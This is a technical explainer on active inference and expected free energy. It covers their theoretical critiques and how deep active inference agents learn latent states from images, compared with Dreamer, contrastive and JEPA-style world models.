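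When preferences are over states, the risk term is KL(q(s|π) ‖ p̃(s)), which compares forecast states with preferred ones, and the ambiguity term stays the same. Millidge and colleagues regard the two forms of G as mathematically equivalent but acknowledge that changing from desired observations to desired states may change behaviour.

Preferences can also be hard, with nearly all the probability on one state, or soft, with the probability spread over several. They can stay the same throughout a task or set an intermediate goal for each step, a method called goal shaping. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri compared the four combinations on a three-by-three grid. The agents started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one. They could see which tile they were on but had to learn where each action led. Of their 256 policies, 6 led to the goal.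 Ten agents of each kind played 200 episodes.

With hard preferences and goal shaping, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft preferences and goal shaping learned more slowly and still failed occasionally in later episodes. Without goal shaping, performance improved at first, dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered. At least 60 per cent of these agents succeeded in most later episodes.

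The researchers traced the failures to the risk term, which can favour policies whose consequences the agent doesn't know. Suppose, for illustration, that the preferences put 0.92 on the goal tile and 0.01 on each of the other eight. If the agent is certain that a step leads to one particular non-goal tile, the risk for that step is 4.61. If it considers all nine tiles equally likely, the risk is only 1.91. A familiar four-step route that reaches the goal on its last step has a total risk of 13.9, because the agent knows that the first three steps end on other tiles. A four-step policy with entirely unknown effects has a total risk of 7.6.

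Torresan and colleagues describe this as an implicit drive to explore, in addition to the two novelty terms. The agents often reached the goal anyway, because they chose actions by adding up probabilities across policies. Someone predicting an agent's next action from its most probable policy would therefore sometimes have been wrong.

### Does expected free energy follow from free energy?

Advocates of active inference have often presented G as what free energy becomes when an agent looks ahead. Millidge and colleagues reconstruct the advocates' argument as a *reductio ad absurdum*. Under the free energy principle, all of an agent's states change so as to lower free energy, including the states that determine its policies. An agent would contradict this if it expected to choose policies that raised its free energy, so it must expect to choose policies that lower it. Since it doesn't know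 its future observations, it averages over them. *Scaling active inference* (2019) also states that G bounds expected surprise, just as variational free energy bounds surprise.

Millidge and colleagues object that the average of future free energy is a different quantity. In their view, a future free energy should keep the two properties that make F useful: it should compare the belief the agent holds after an observation with its model, and it should be an upper bound on surprise. They define a "free energy of the future" that has both:

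FEF(π) = E_q[ln q(s|o, π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

The free energy of the future (FEF) differs from G only in its first term, where FEF uses the belief after the observation and G uses the forecast from before it. The two terms differ by the expected information gain, so G = FEF − information gain. G therefore includes a drive to explore because its definition subtracts information gain, and the paper concludes that this drive does not come from minimising free energy into the future.

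They also find that G is usually a lower bound on the expected surprise under the preferences, −E_q[ln p̃(o)], rather than the intended upper bound. In the cue-and-gamble example, this expected surprise is 2.254 for both actions. With exact posteriors, G is lower than the expected surprise by the amount of information gained, so the gap is larger for the cue, the more informative action, whose G is 1.561. G is an upper bound only if the error in the approximate posterior is larger than the information gain.

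According to Millidge and colleagues, an agent that minimised FEF would explore as little as possible. The effect is milder in the cue-and-gamble example. With exact posteriors, a better fit to the observations offsets the penalty for information, so FEF is 2.254 for both actions and the agent is indifferent between them.

The same paper proposes another objective, the free energy of the expected future (FEEF), which is the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires:

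FEEF(π) = KL(q(o, s|π) ‖ p̃(o, s))

FEEF rewards information gain. Once the observation is known, it reduces to variational free energy, so one objective can serve both perception and planning. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) extends FEEF to include the model's parameters and sets policy probabilities to softmax(−FEEF). Millidge and colleagues suggest FEEF as a fairly direct replacement for G, but the two can lead to different choices because FEEF equals G minus ambiguity. In the example, FEEF is 1.561 for both the cue and the gamble, so an agent using it would also be indifferent between them.

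The paper disputes only the claim that the free energy principle requires agents to seek information. It does not object to using G, and it accepts that seeking information may well improve performance in the long run.

### Recasting planning as ordinary inference

More recent work keeps variational free energy as the objective and changes the model instead. F contains the negative logarithm of the model's probabilities, so multiplying the model by exp(information gain) subtracts the information gain from F. Nuijten and colleagues add three such factors, called epistemic priors. These favour policies that keep many future states possible, states that produce unambiguous observations, and outcomes informative about the parameters. They prove that the free energy of the enlarged model equals the average G of the agent's policies plus a complexity term, up to a constant. Minimising this free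 energy gives policy probabilities of softmax(−G), adjusted for complexity and any prior weighting of policies.

An earlier version of the paper, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), claims that this restores the theory's alignment with the free energy principle. De Vries, a co-author, likewise argues that a single objective covers perception, learning, planning and control.

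In the T-maze, agents with the epistemic priors visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes, as did agents that used G in the conventional way. Agents that minimised free energy with preferences but no epistemic priors never visited the cue and chose the correct arm 48 per cent of the time.

The formulation also helped with tasks where a fixed action sequence fails because the agent needs to react. In the paper's "reactivity maze", visiting the cue sends the agent to a random location, so it cannot decide its next move in advance. Conventional planning with G scores each complete sequence separately and cannot account for the agent's ability to react. With this method, the agent visited the cue in 66 per cent of episodes and succeeded in 61 per cent. The new method infers an action for each state the agent might reach, and it succeeded every time. Sophisticated inference, an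 existing method that plans recursively over future beliefs, succeeded in 94 per cent of episodes.

In a larger grid world, where the agent had to find a key and open a door, the epistemic priors made no difference to the success rate, which was 89 per cent both with them and with a different correction that stops the planner from assuming chance events will turn out favourably. With neither, the agent succeeded in 4 per cent of episodes. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) concludes that planning properly with G requires both epistemic terms and a planning correction, and reports that agents performed worse in three grid worlds when either was left out. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) explains that the correction cancels a reward that variational free energy otherwise gives for keeping actions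 random. The paper also adds epistemic priors for the parameters of observations and transitions.

*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (Kouw, 2026) starts from a difficulty close to the one Millidge and colleagues identified, that G is no longer a KL divergence because it averages over unobserved outcomes. Kouw keeps a conventional free energy and requires future observations to carry a minimum amount of information about states and parameters. For one weight on this constraint, the solution is the same as minimising G. When the constraint has no effect, the agent loses its drive to seek information.

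These results show that planning with G can be an instance of minimising variational free energy, given a suitable model. They don't show that minimising free energy leads to G, because the modeller has to put the drive to explore into the model or the constraints. Millidge and colleagues' point that free energy alone gives no reason to explore therefore still holds, as the agents that never visited the cue illustrate. Nuijten and colleagues write that they construct the priors so that G appears in the result. Unlike ordinary priors, which are fixed in advance, these depend on the belief the agent is still computing, so the agent has to find a belief and priors that are consistent with each other. They report that standard optimisation did this reliably in their tests. The benefit is that general-purpose inference methods can then do the planning.

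### Control as inference and reward maximisation

Control as inference, an approach from machine learning, also treats planning as a probability problem. It adds a variable for success, whose probability rises exponentially with reward, and computes which actions are likely given that the agent succeeded. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) finds that one earlier version of active inference is a special case of this approach, and that active inference, control as inference and expected utility differ mainly in how they treat the desired distribution. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent formulation of active inference from inference-based control of partially observed systems.

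Conditioning on success can make an agent too optimistic. In the cue-and-gamble example, success probabilities of 1 after a win, 0.135 after a cue and 0.018 after a loss keep the differences between the log preferences the same. The gamble then succeeds with probability 0.509, compared with 0.135 for the cue. Because control as inference conditions on success, it assigns the gamble a probability of 0.79, although both actions have the same expected log preference. The planning correction described above removes this optimism.

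An agent that maximises reward may also seek information, provided it plans over what it will believe after each observation. Suppose the agent has two moves and its reward is the log preference before normalisation. Its expected reward is 1.6 if it looks at the cue and then gambles on the side indicated, and 1.28 if it gambles twice, using the first result to choose the side for the second. Looking at the cue is better even without an epistemic term, because the information helps with the next move. With only one move left, there is no later move for the information to improve, yet the agent that minimises G still chooses the cue with probability 0.58. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) describes epistemic value as an especially salient difference between active inference and classic POMDP methods.

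The risk term also makes the agent behave differently from a reward maximiser, because it penalises any mismatch between the outcomes the agent expects and its preferred distribution. Suppose an agent can always see where it is and prefers tile A with probability 0.7 and tile B with probability 0.3. Going to A for certain has a G of 0.357. An unreliable route that ends at A seven times in ten, and at B otherwise, has a G of zero, so the agent prefers it, whereas a reward maximiser would go straight to A.

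This difference disappears as the preferences become extremely sharp. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves that, in this limit, standard active inference maximises reward when planning one step ahead but not further, while sophisticated inference maximises reward over any finite number of steps. Both results require exact inference and known transition probabilities, and a deep agent normally has neither.

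Setting preferences involves the same design choices as writing a reward function. Torresan and colleagues compare hard preferences to sparse rewards, and goal shaping to rewarding intermediate steps.

### How actions select the training data

An agent learns from the observations its actions produce, so the rule for choosing actions also determines what its model is trained on. Suppose lever A wins with a known probability of 0.6. Lever B wins with probability 0.9, but the agent has tried it once and lost. The agent started with counts of one win and one loss for B, so it now has one win and two losses and estimates the probability of a win at 0.33. With log preferences of 2 for a win and −2 for a loss, B's expected preference is 1.07 nats worse than A's. The novelty of trying B again offsets only 0.14 nats of that. An agent that always takes the policy with the lowest G will never pull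 B again, and its estimate will stay at 0.33. Its model still predicts the results of lever A correctly, so its observations never reveal the error.

If the agent sampled actions from softmax(−G), it would at first try B about 28 per cent of the time, and these trials would soon correct the estimate. A high γ makes such trials rare, and an extremely high γ can leave an agent stuck on a single action.

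The grid-world agents showed a similar trade-off. Those with hard preferences and goal shaping were the most successful, but they settled on one route to the goal and learned less about where other actions led. Agents without goal shaping made more mistakes but eventually found all six successful routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest this might make them more robust if one route were blocked.

A deep agent's networks likewise learn from the images its own behaviour produces. If the robot at the table never moves its camera round the box, it has no images to teach it what the area behind the box looks like.

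## How a deep active inference agent learns states from images

A deep active inference agent replaces the hand-written tables with three neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a belief about the current state, the decoder turns a state back into an image, and the transition network predicts the next state from the current state and an action. All three start with random weights, and the agent trains them to lower variational free energy.

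### One training step

Suppose the robot at the table has just moved its arm. It stores the image from before the move, the motor command, and the image from after the move. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe triplets like this as the usual training data. The agent draws batches of them from its stored experience and typically alternates between training and collecting more. Designers can also collect all the data beforehand, from an agent that acts at random or from an expert, which helps when trial and error would be expensive or unsafe.

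The new image enters the encoder, which outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the hidden state. Together these outputs define the approximate posterior. Suppose one of these numbers has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, written N(1.0, 0.2²). Researchers call this single pass through a trained network amortised inference. Ueltzhöffer notes that it is very fast but assumes that one fixed function can map every input to a good belief, which somewhat limits how far the agent can adapt to context.

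Next, the agent draws a state at random from this belief. A random draw would normally block backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight in a network affects the loss. The reparameterisation trick avoids this by drawing a number ε from a standard normal distribution and computing s = μ + σε. If ε is 0.5, the sampled state is 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1. All the randomness is in ε, and s changes smoothly with the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, so gradients can pass through the sample to the encoder.

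The decoder takes the sampled state and predicts the image. For a black-and-white image, it can output the probability that each pixel is white. If a pixel is white and its predicted probability was 0.9, it adds −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 nats to the reconstruction error. If the probability was 0.5, it adds 0.693 nats. Another common choice is to treat each pixel as Gaussian with a fixed variance. The error is then proportional to the squared difference between the real and predicted pixel values, apart from an added constant.

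The transition network, meanwhile, takes the previous state and the motor command and predicts the new state without access to the new image. Suppose it predicts N(0.6, 0.4²) for the number that the encoder put at N(1.0, 0.2²). The loss for this step is

F = −E_q[ln p(o_t|s_t)] + KL(q(s_t) ‖ p(s_t|s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}))

This is the accuracy and complexity form of free energy, with the transition network's prediction as the prior. The first term is the reconstruction error, which the agent usually estimates from a single sampled state. The second measures how far the encoder's belief is from the prediction. For each batch, backpropagation is used to adjust the networks' weights slightly to lower F. The loss contains no term for blocks, arms or positions.

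As Mazzaglia and colleagues point out, machine learning researchers use the same loss to train variational autoencoders, which compress images and reconstruct them. A standard variational autoencoder has no transition network and compares every belief with the same fixed distribution, N(0, 1). A deep active inference agent compares each belief with a distribution that changes at every step, depending on the agent's previous state and action.

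### What a wrong prediction costs

When both distributions are Gaussian and treat the numbers in the state as independent, the KL divergence has an exact formula. For each number it is

KL = ln(σ_p / σ_q) + (σ_q² + (μ_q − μ_p)²) / (2σ_p²) − ½

where q is the encoder's belief and p is the prediction. The agent adds up the results over all the numbers in the state. In the example, the three parts are 0.693, 0.625 and −0.5, for a total of 0.818 nats. The table shows how the cost changes if one of the networks gives a different output.

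| Encoder | Prediction | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| N(1.0, 0.2²) | N(0.6, 0.4²) | 0.818 |
| N(1.0, 0.2²) | N(1.0, 0.4²) | 0.318 |
| N(1.0, 0.2²) | N(0.6, 0.2²) | 2.000 |
| N(0.9, 0.2²) | N(0.6, 0.4²) | 0.599 |

If the predicted mean is right, the penalty falls to 0.318 nats. It doesn't reach zero because the prediction is twice as wide as the encoder's belief, so the agent still learns something from the image. If the predicted mean is wrong but the prediction is as narrow as the encoder's belief, the penalty rises to 2 nats. Training therefore makes the transition network widen its predictions where it tends to be wrong.

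In the last row, the encoder moves its belief towards the prediction, which lowers the KL term by 0.219 nats. This move lowers F if the reconstruction error rises by less than that. The agent's states are thus a compromise between describing the current image and being easy to predict from the previous state. If the encoder copies the prediction for one of the numbers, that number adds nothing to the KL term but carries no new information from the image. Minimising F favours putting information into a number only if this reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the KL term.

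Small objects may not meet this condition. Suppose a block covers 16 of the 4,096 pixels in a black-and-white image. If the decoder raises the probability it gives to the correct value of each of those pixels from 0.5 to 0.9, the reconstruction error falls by 9.4 nats. Raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.91 for every pixel in the image reduces the error by 45 nats. Mazzaglia and colleagues warn that pixel errors can lead a model to leave out small but important features while using capacity on the exact texture of a wall.

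### The first agents had no cameras

The earliest deep active inference agents learned from a few sensor readings. Ueltzhöffer's mountain car received a noisy reading of its position, a second reading that was a nonlinear function of the position, and a signal of its own motor command. It had no sensor for velocity. The hidden state had ten numbers, and the encoder received the previous state and the new readings, so the agent could combine information over time. Ueltzhöffer concludes from the car's behaviour that it came to represent its velocity. The car has to push left at the start and right when it later passes the same point, so it could not choose the correct direction from its position alone.

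Ueltzhöffer set one of the ten numbers by hand. He fixed the encoder so that this number was always about a tenth of the position reading. He also fixed the model's expectation for it at 0.1 for the last ten of the 30 time steps, so the agent expected to be at position 1.0, high on the opposite slope. He could state the goal this way only because he knew what the number meant.

The agent could not use backpropagation alone to train its networks. Its actions affect its later readings through the physics of the hill, and it does not know the equations, so it cannot compute how changing its weights would change what it senses. Ueltzhöffer instead used evolution strategies, a method that needs only the value of the free energy. Each update generated 10,000 slightly different sets of weights, ran one simulated car with each, and shifted the average weights toward values that gave lower free energy.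 At first the cars drove straight at the slope and got stuck. After about 250 updates, they began to back up before climbing, and free energy fell sharply. The full 30,000 updates took less than three and a half hours on a single graphics card.

The trained model was accurate only for familiar behaviour. Ueltzhöffer gave it the agent's usual sequence of motor commands, shifted by ten time steps, and sampled the trajectories it predicted. For the first ten steps, the model predicted that the car would stay where it was despite a strong push to the left. He suggests that the agent kept so closely to its one successful route that it experienced only a small part of what could happen, and he expects a noisier environment would have produced a more complete model.

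Çatal, Verbelen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference*, separated learning from acting. They also used the mountain car, with a noisy position sensor as the only input and a hidden state of four numbers. They recorded an agent acting at random, then trained the encoder, decoder and transition network on the recording. This training required no gradients through the physics of the hill, so ordinary gradient descent was enough. The trained agent then used expected free energy to choose between courses of action, simulating 100 trajectories for each. Each course of action covered 90 steps, with a choice between left and right throttle every 30 steps.

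They could set the goal without knowing what any of the four numbers meant. They drove the car up the hill by hand, recorded the state the encoder produced at the top, and used a Gaussian centred on that state as the agent's preferred distribution. Designers can use the same method with images. The agent then tries to reach a state like the one in the demonstration, but the method doesn't show which features of the demonstration that state captures.

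The agent also depended on a setting, ρ, that Çatal and colleagues chose by hand. Even with a quite accurate model, the risk term favoured driving straight at the hill, because risk is summed over every step and rises when the agent backs away from the goal. They therefore divided the ambiguity term by ρ. With ρ = 0.1, which made ambiguity count ten times as much, the agent preferred to back up first. Çatal and colleagues mention images only as a possible extension.

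Several other agents from this period had no learned hidden states, or no way to plan with them. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) reviewed agents whose code was public. They found that one was described mathematically in terms of hidden states, but its code had no encoder or decoder and predicted the next observation directly from the current one. Controllers for three humanoid robots consisted only of a decoder. A model of the rubber-hand illusion had an encoder and a decoder but no transition network. An agent described as "deep active inference" may therefore lack states of the kind discussed here.

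### A complete agent with four networks

Champion and colleagues describe the agent that Fountas, Sajid and colleagues (2020) presented in *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* as the most ambitious and complete implementation. It learned from images, and its hidden state had ten numbers. It had an encoder, a decoder, a transition network and a habitual network, which maps a state directly to probabilities for each action. The loss has a third term for this last network:

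F = reconstruction error + KL(encoder ‖ transition prediction) + KL(habit ‖ planner)

The supplement to *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* shows that each network trained on only part of this loss: the encoder and decoder on the first two terms, the transition network on the second, and the habitual network on the third. The encoder and decoder started with a learning rate ten times that of the other two networks. In some runs, the researchers at first compared the encoder's belief with a fixed N(0, 1), as in a standard variational autoencoder, then gradually shifted 80 per cent of the weight to the transition network's prediction. They report that this sped up training without changing the agent's behaviour.

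The encoder receives only the current image, unlike the encoders in the two mountain-car designs, which take the previous state as an input. If a robot with this kind of encoder pushed a block behind a box, the next image would not show the block, and the new belief would have no direct record of where it went. The transition network can predict where the block should be, but the encoder does not receive this prediction.

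To plan, the agent has to estimate expected free energy for many sequences of actions. Part of that estimate is how much information it expects to gain about its own parameters. It estimates its uncertainty about them with dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass. Fountas and colleagues treat each pass as a draw from the agent's belief about its parameters. If predictions differ widely from pass to pass, the agent is uncertain about how its environment works and should learn more by trying the action.

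Champion and colleagues found an inconsistency in this scheme. The parameters are unknowns with a probability distribution in the expected free energy, but fixed weights in the variational free energy used to train the networks. They therefore question whether the agent's expected free energy really is the expectation of its free energy. They also found that the derivation relies on two independence assumptions without proving them, which their own derivation avoids, and that the published code differs from the paper in places.

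### Searching ahead and forming habits

Instead of scoring every sequence of actions, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising branches and ignores most of the rest. The root of the tree is the encoder's mean for the current image. From each state it has already explored, the search favours the action with the highest value of

U = −G̃ + c × Q(a|s) / (1 + N)

where G̃ is the current estimate of expected free energy, Q(a|s) is the habitual network's probability for the action, N is how often the search has already tried it, and c sets the strength of exploration. When the search reaches a new state, the transition network predicts what follows, and the agent computes the expected free energy there and adds the result to every state on the path back to the root.

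The agent chooses each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the visits. If the search has tried "left" 60 times out of 100, the agent goes left with probability 0.6. The search stops after a maximum number of loops, or earlier if one action's share exceeds an even share by more than a threshold. With three actions and a threshold of 0.1, it stops once an action has more than about 43 per cent of the visits.

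The habitual network learns to reproduce the agent's past actions, and can then choose actions without a search. To predict what the agent will do, a person has to know whether its actions are being chosen by this network or by planning. Planned actions depend on the encoder, the decoder and the transition network, so a mistaken prediction about the future can change them, whereas habitual actions depend on the current state but not on any such prediction.

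A number called ω links the habit to the learning of states. The agent divides the variance of the transition network's predictions by ω, so a higher ω makes the predictions more precise. ω is low when the habitual network disagrees with the planner and rises as they come to agree. With Fountas and colleagues' settings, it could vary between 1.5 and 2.5 in one environment and between 5 and 7 in the other.

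In the earlier example, where the encoder gives N(1.0, 0.2²) and the transition network gives N(0.6, 0.4²), the KL divergence would be 0.93 nats with ω at 1.5 and 1.30 nats with ω at 2.5. The same difference between the two networks' outputs therefore produces a larger divergence as the agent forms habits, unless the transition network learns to widen its predictions. Fountas and colleagues compare this effect to attention because it determines which transitions the agent learns in detail, and they expected it to encourage disentanglement.

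### How well the agent performed

Dynamic dSprites uses simple images of a single shape, and the researchers know the true shape, size, rotation and position in each image. The agent moves the shape left, right, up or down. When the shape crosses the bottom border, the agent receives a reward between −1 and 1 that depends on the shape and where it crossed. The top pixels of the image display the reward, and the agent's prior preferences favour images that show a high reward.

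Fountas and colleagues compared four versions of the agent. The first only maximised reward. The second also valued information about states, and the third valued information about both states and parameters. The fourth valued information about states but gave less weight to reward. All four collected similar amounts of reward. The three that valued information visited more positions and reconstructed the reward more accurately. All four were about equally good at reconstructing the current image and predicting images five steps ahead. Training one agent took about 26 hours.

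The second environment, Animal-AI, is a three-dimensional arena in which the agent moves towards green objects and avoids red ones, using colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers compared their agent with DQN, A2C and PPO2, three reinforcement learning methods that do not learn a model of the environment. After the same amount of training, the agent performed considerably better than DQN and A2C and about as well as PPO2, and its results varied substantially less from run to run than PPO2's.

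The researchers say the comparison illustrates that the agent can work in complex environments and is "not ... a thorough benchmark". They ran the other three methods with default settings. For the reported Animal-AI results, they trained their own agent on data from a hand-written rule, "move in the direction of the greenest pixels", because letting the agent collect its own data required too much computing. The rule already does much of what the task rewards, whereas A2C and PPO2 normally learn from their own actions, which are close to random at first. The result shows that the agent can learn a usable model from such data and plan with it, but not that active inference explores or learns better than the other methods.

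In a harder version, the researchers withheld the image at random time steps, so the agent had to rely on the transition network's predictions. It could still navigate, though less successfully the longer it went without images. This is direct evidence that its predicted states contained useful information about the arena for at least a short time.

Fountas and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether using the full expected free energy has significant benefits over using the reward term alone when the aim is only to collect reward. Champion and colleagues built a series of simpler agents step by step and tested them on a dSprites task. Only the agents that maximised reward solved it.

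### Almost the same loss in Dreamer

Researchers in reinforcement learning arrived at a very similar design, in which an agent learns a "world model", a network that predicts how its environment will change. The best-known agents of this kind belong to the Dreamer family. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the equations for their usual structure, the recurrent state-space model. The state consists of a memory, which the network updates deterministically from the previous state and action, and a random part, which represents uncertainty like the hidden state described above. One network predicts the random part from the memory alone, and another infers it from the memory and the new image.

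*DWMP* (2026) uses such a model to help a humanoid robot cross obstacles. It describes the loss as the sum of an image reconstruction error, a reward prediction error and the KL divergence between the inferred and predicted states, with an adjustable weight on the KL divergence. Without the reward term and the weight, this is the loss of a deep active inference agent.

The two approaches differ much more in how they choose actions. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) explains that Dreamer trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward, entirely on trajectories that the world model generates. The critic also accounts for reward beyond the point where each trajectory ends. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) adds that the model has a component that predicts whether an episode will continue.

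| | Fountas and colleagues' agent | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the current state | From the current image | From the current image and memory |
| Loss for learning states | Reconstruction error and KL divergence | Reconstruction error, reward prediction error and KL divergence |
| Reward | Part of the image | A separate prediction |
| Choice of actions | Tree search for low expected free energy, and a habitual network | An actor that maximises predicted reward |

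The state-learning loss and the planner are separate, so designers can combine them freely. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* uses states with a deterministic part and a random part, as in Dreamer, and trains the encoder, decoder and dynamics together by minimising variational free energy. Hu (2022), in *Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, describes a self-driving system as a case of active inference and trains it with the same kind of variational bound, but its driving policy learns from expert demonstrations.

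### What active inference contributes to the states

Many properties of the learned states follow from the shared loss. The states compress the image, are easier to predict than pixels, and have a variance because the encoder outputs one. A Dreamer agent's states have these properties for the same reasons, although its designers did not start from the free energy principle. Finding that an active inference agent has learned a neat representation of position is therefore not yet evidence for active inference, since a variational autoencoder or a Dreamer model trained on the same data might have learned it too.

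Expected free energy can still affect the states indirectly, by changing which images the agent collects. The four versions of the dSprites agent are a useful test of this because they shared a basic design but scored actions differently. The versions whose scores favored information saw more positions and reconstructed the reward better, but they did not reconstruct images better. This suggests a limited effect in one simple environment. In Animal-AI, expected free energy could not have had this effect because a fixed rule supplied the data. The factor ω affects the states more directly, because it changes the loss according to how well habit and planner agree, but it is specific to this agent, and most deep active inference agents do not need it.

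The planner also determines which parts of the model affect behaviour. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) explains that the decoder in a recurrent state-space model provides a training signal and lets people inspect predictions, but that the agent does not need it while learning what to do. A decoded image from Dreamer therefore shows something about the state, but the actor never uses the image. Fountas and colleagues' agent uses its decoder to plan, because it compares predicted images with its preferences and estimates how ambiguous the images are. It also uses the variances of its states to compute information gain, so errors in those variances can directly distort its choices.

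Changing the planner does not recover information missing from the states. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent state-space model on 96,000 frames of expert driving in a simulator, using Dreamer's version of the KL loss. They then planned with a form of expected free energy. For preferences, they fitted a distribution to the model's states during expert driving without obstacles. They expected this distribution to give lower probability to states with an obstacle ahead, but it gave those states higher probability. They corrected this by adding a second distribution for states to avoid, but the car still did not avoid any obstacles.

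To find out why, they trained a version of the model with an additional classifier to detect obstacles from the state. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.85 on states the encoder inferred from real images, but only 0.71 on states imagined 15 steps ahead. The planner works with imagined states, so it had less information about the obstacle than the encoder did. Its epistemic term, which measured disagreement among five transition networks, did not reveal this loss. The term scored 0.52 at distinguishing scenes with and without obstacles, no better than chance, because all five networks lost the information in the same way and their predictions still agreed.

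The same car avoided all 28 obstacles when the researchers gave it the obstacles' coordinates and several hand-built aids for changing lanes. Kwon and colleagues stress that they studied one trained model on three fixed routes. They trained the classifier on inferred states, so its score may have fallen partly because imagined states differ from inferred ones. They think this is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because the score kept falling as the imagined states reached further into the future. A constant difference between the two kinds of state would have caused a single drop at the first step.

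## Variants that change what the learned state contains

A planner cannot use information that is missing from the state, as Kwon and colleagues' car showed. To keep that information, researchers have to change the loss function or the networks. They have tried removing the decoder, giving the agent separate slow and fast states, and reserving separate numbers in the state for different properties of an object. Each change also affects how a person can inspect the state.

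### Matching images instead of redrawing them

*Contrastive Active Inference* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt, 2021) replaces the decoder with a critic to keep the state from filling up with irrelevant pixel detail. The critic is a network that takes an image and a state and scores how well they match.

Their derivation adds ln p(o), which does not depend on the agent's belief, to the free energy. Averaged over many observations, the result is

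F + ln p(o) = KL(q(s_t|o_t) ‖ p(s_t|s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})) − I(S_t; O_t)

The KL term is the one from the standard loss. I is the mutual information, the average number of nats that the state reveals about the image. The agent estimates it by comparing the matching image with others, K images in all:

I_NCE = E[ln(e^{f(o,s)} / ((1/K) Σ_j e^{f(o_j,s)}))]

where f is the critic's score. Suppose there are four images, and the critic gives the matching one a score of 3 and the others 1, 0 and 0. The matching image's share of the exponentiated scores is 0.81, so this state contributes ln(0.81 × 4), or 1.18 nats. On average the estimate does not exceed the true mutual information, so the new loss is still an upper bound on free energy, apart from the added constant.

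The estimate also cannot exceed ln K, which is 1.39 nats for four images. In the robot arm experiments described below, the agent compared each state with its own image and 899 others, 29 from the same episode and 870 from different ones, so the ceiling was ln 900, or 6.8 nats. Once a state can be reliably matched to its own image among the 900, this term does not reward recording more information. The state can discard whatever all the images share, but the objective does not favor information about the arm over other details that distinguish the images. A moving background is one such detail, so only an experiment can show whether the state ignores it.

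To plan, the agent uses the same critic to score imagined states against an image of the goal, so it does not have to generate images. An actor network learns to choose actions, as in Dreamer. The planning objective no longer has a separate term for information gain. Mazzaglia and colleagues compare the part of the objective that involves non-matching images to reducing ambiguity.

"Contrastive Active Inference" compares four agents with similar architectures: Dreamer, Dreamer with the contrastive loss, active inference with a decoder, and contrastive active inference. The two Dreamer agents received rewards, while the active inference agents received only a goal image. The contrastive agents' critic needed 15.4 million multiply-accumulate operations, compared with 212.2 million for the decoder. Active inference with a decoder took 3.24 times as long to run as Dreamer, and the contrastive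 agents took 0.84 times as long.

In a simple grid world, the contrastive agent came close to the two Dreamer agents, while the active inference agent with a decoder mostly averaged rewards below 0.4 out of a possible 1. The difference was larger when a two-jointed arm had to touch a sphere. The contrastive agent learned this task fastest of the four, and the agent with a decoder failed in every run. It compared imagined images with the goal image pixel by pixel, and most of the pixels showed the same background, so a completely different arm pose scored 0.98, compared with 1.00 for the goal.

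In the hardest version, videos played behind the arm, and the colours and camera angle varied. Dreamer failed, but Dreamer with the contrastive loss succeeded. So did the contrastive active inference agent, even though its goal image still had the original plain background. The improvement therefore came from the contrastive loss and not from active inference as such.

### Inspecting a state without a decoder

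Mazzaglia and colleagues found out why Dreamer had failed by looking at images decoded from its states. The images reproduced many details of the background but not the pose of the arm. A contrastive agent doesn't produce such images, so its failures can't be examined this way.

A person could still use its critic to rank stored images by how well they match a state, or to check whether the same arm pose scores differently against two backgrounds. These tests show which differences affect the score, but only for images that someone thinks to try, whereas a decoded image can also show an error that nobody was looking for.

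In the grid world, the researchers calculated the value each agent assigned to every tile. The contrastive agent assigned high values to all the corners, though the goal was in only one of them. They take this as a sign that it had captured something meaningful, since the other corners resemble the goal. They also warn that an agent that has never seen its goal may settle for the most similar state it has seen.

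Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) have no decoder and usually don't use non-matching images. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a predictor forecasts the next list from the current one and the action. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) explains that if training reduces only the forecasting error, the encoder can output the same numbers for every image. The forecasts are then perfect, but the state contains no information about the images. Designers prevent this collapse with a regulariser, an extra loss term that keeps the states spread out.

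Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026) argue in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* that whether such training still minimises free energy depends on the regulariser. Under their assumptions, a state is more informative when its entropy across images is higher, but this entropy is hard to compute. They build on a result by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), who showed that VICReg, a common regulariser, corresponds to an estimate that adds up the log variances of the individual numbers in the state. This estimate is an upper bound, so training can raise it without raising the entropy. For instance, two Gaussian numbers with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.99 have 1.96 nats less entropy than two independent ones with the same variances, yet the estimate is the same for both pairs. VICReg also penalises correlations, which limits this error but is not guaranteed to remove it.

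SIGReg, a newer regulariser, pushes the states towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. Arnez and Gomez-Villa prove that if SIGReg succeeds completely, the loss is a valid free energy. They leave experiments to later work.

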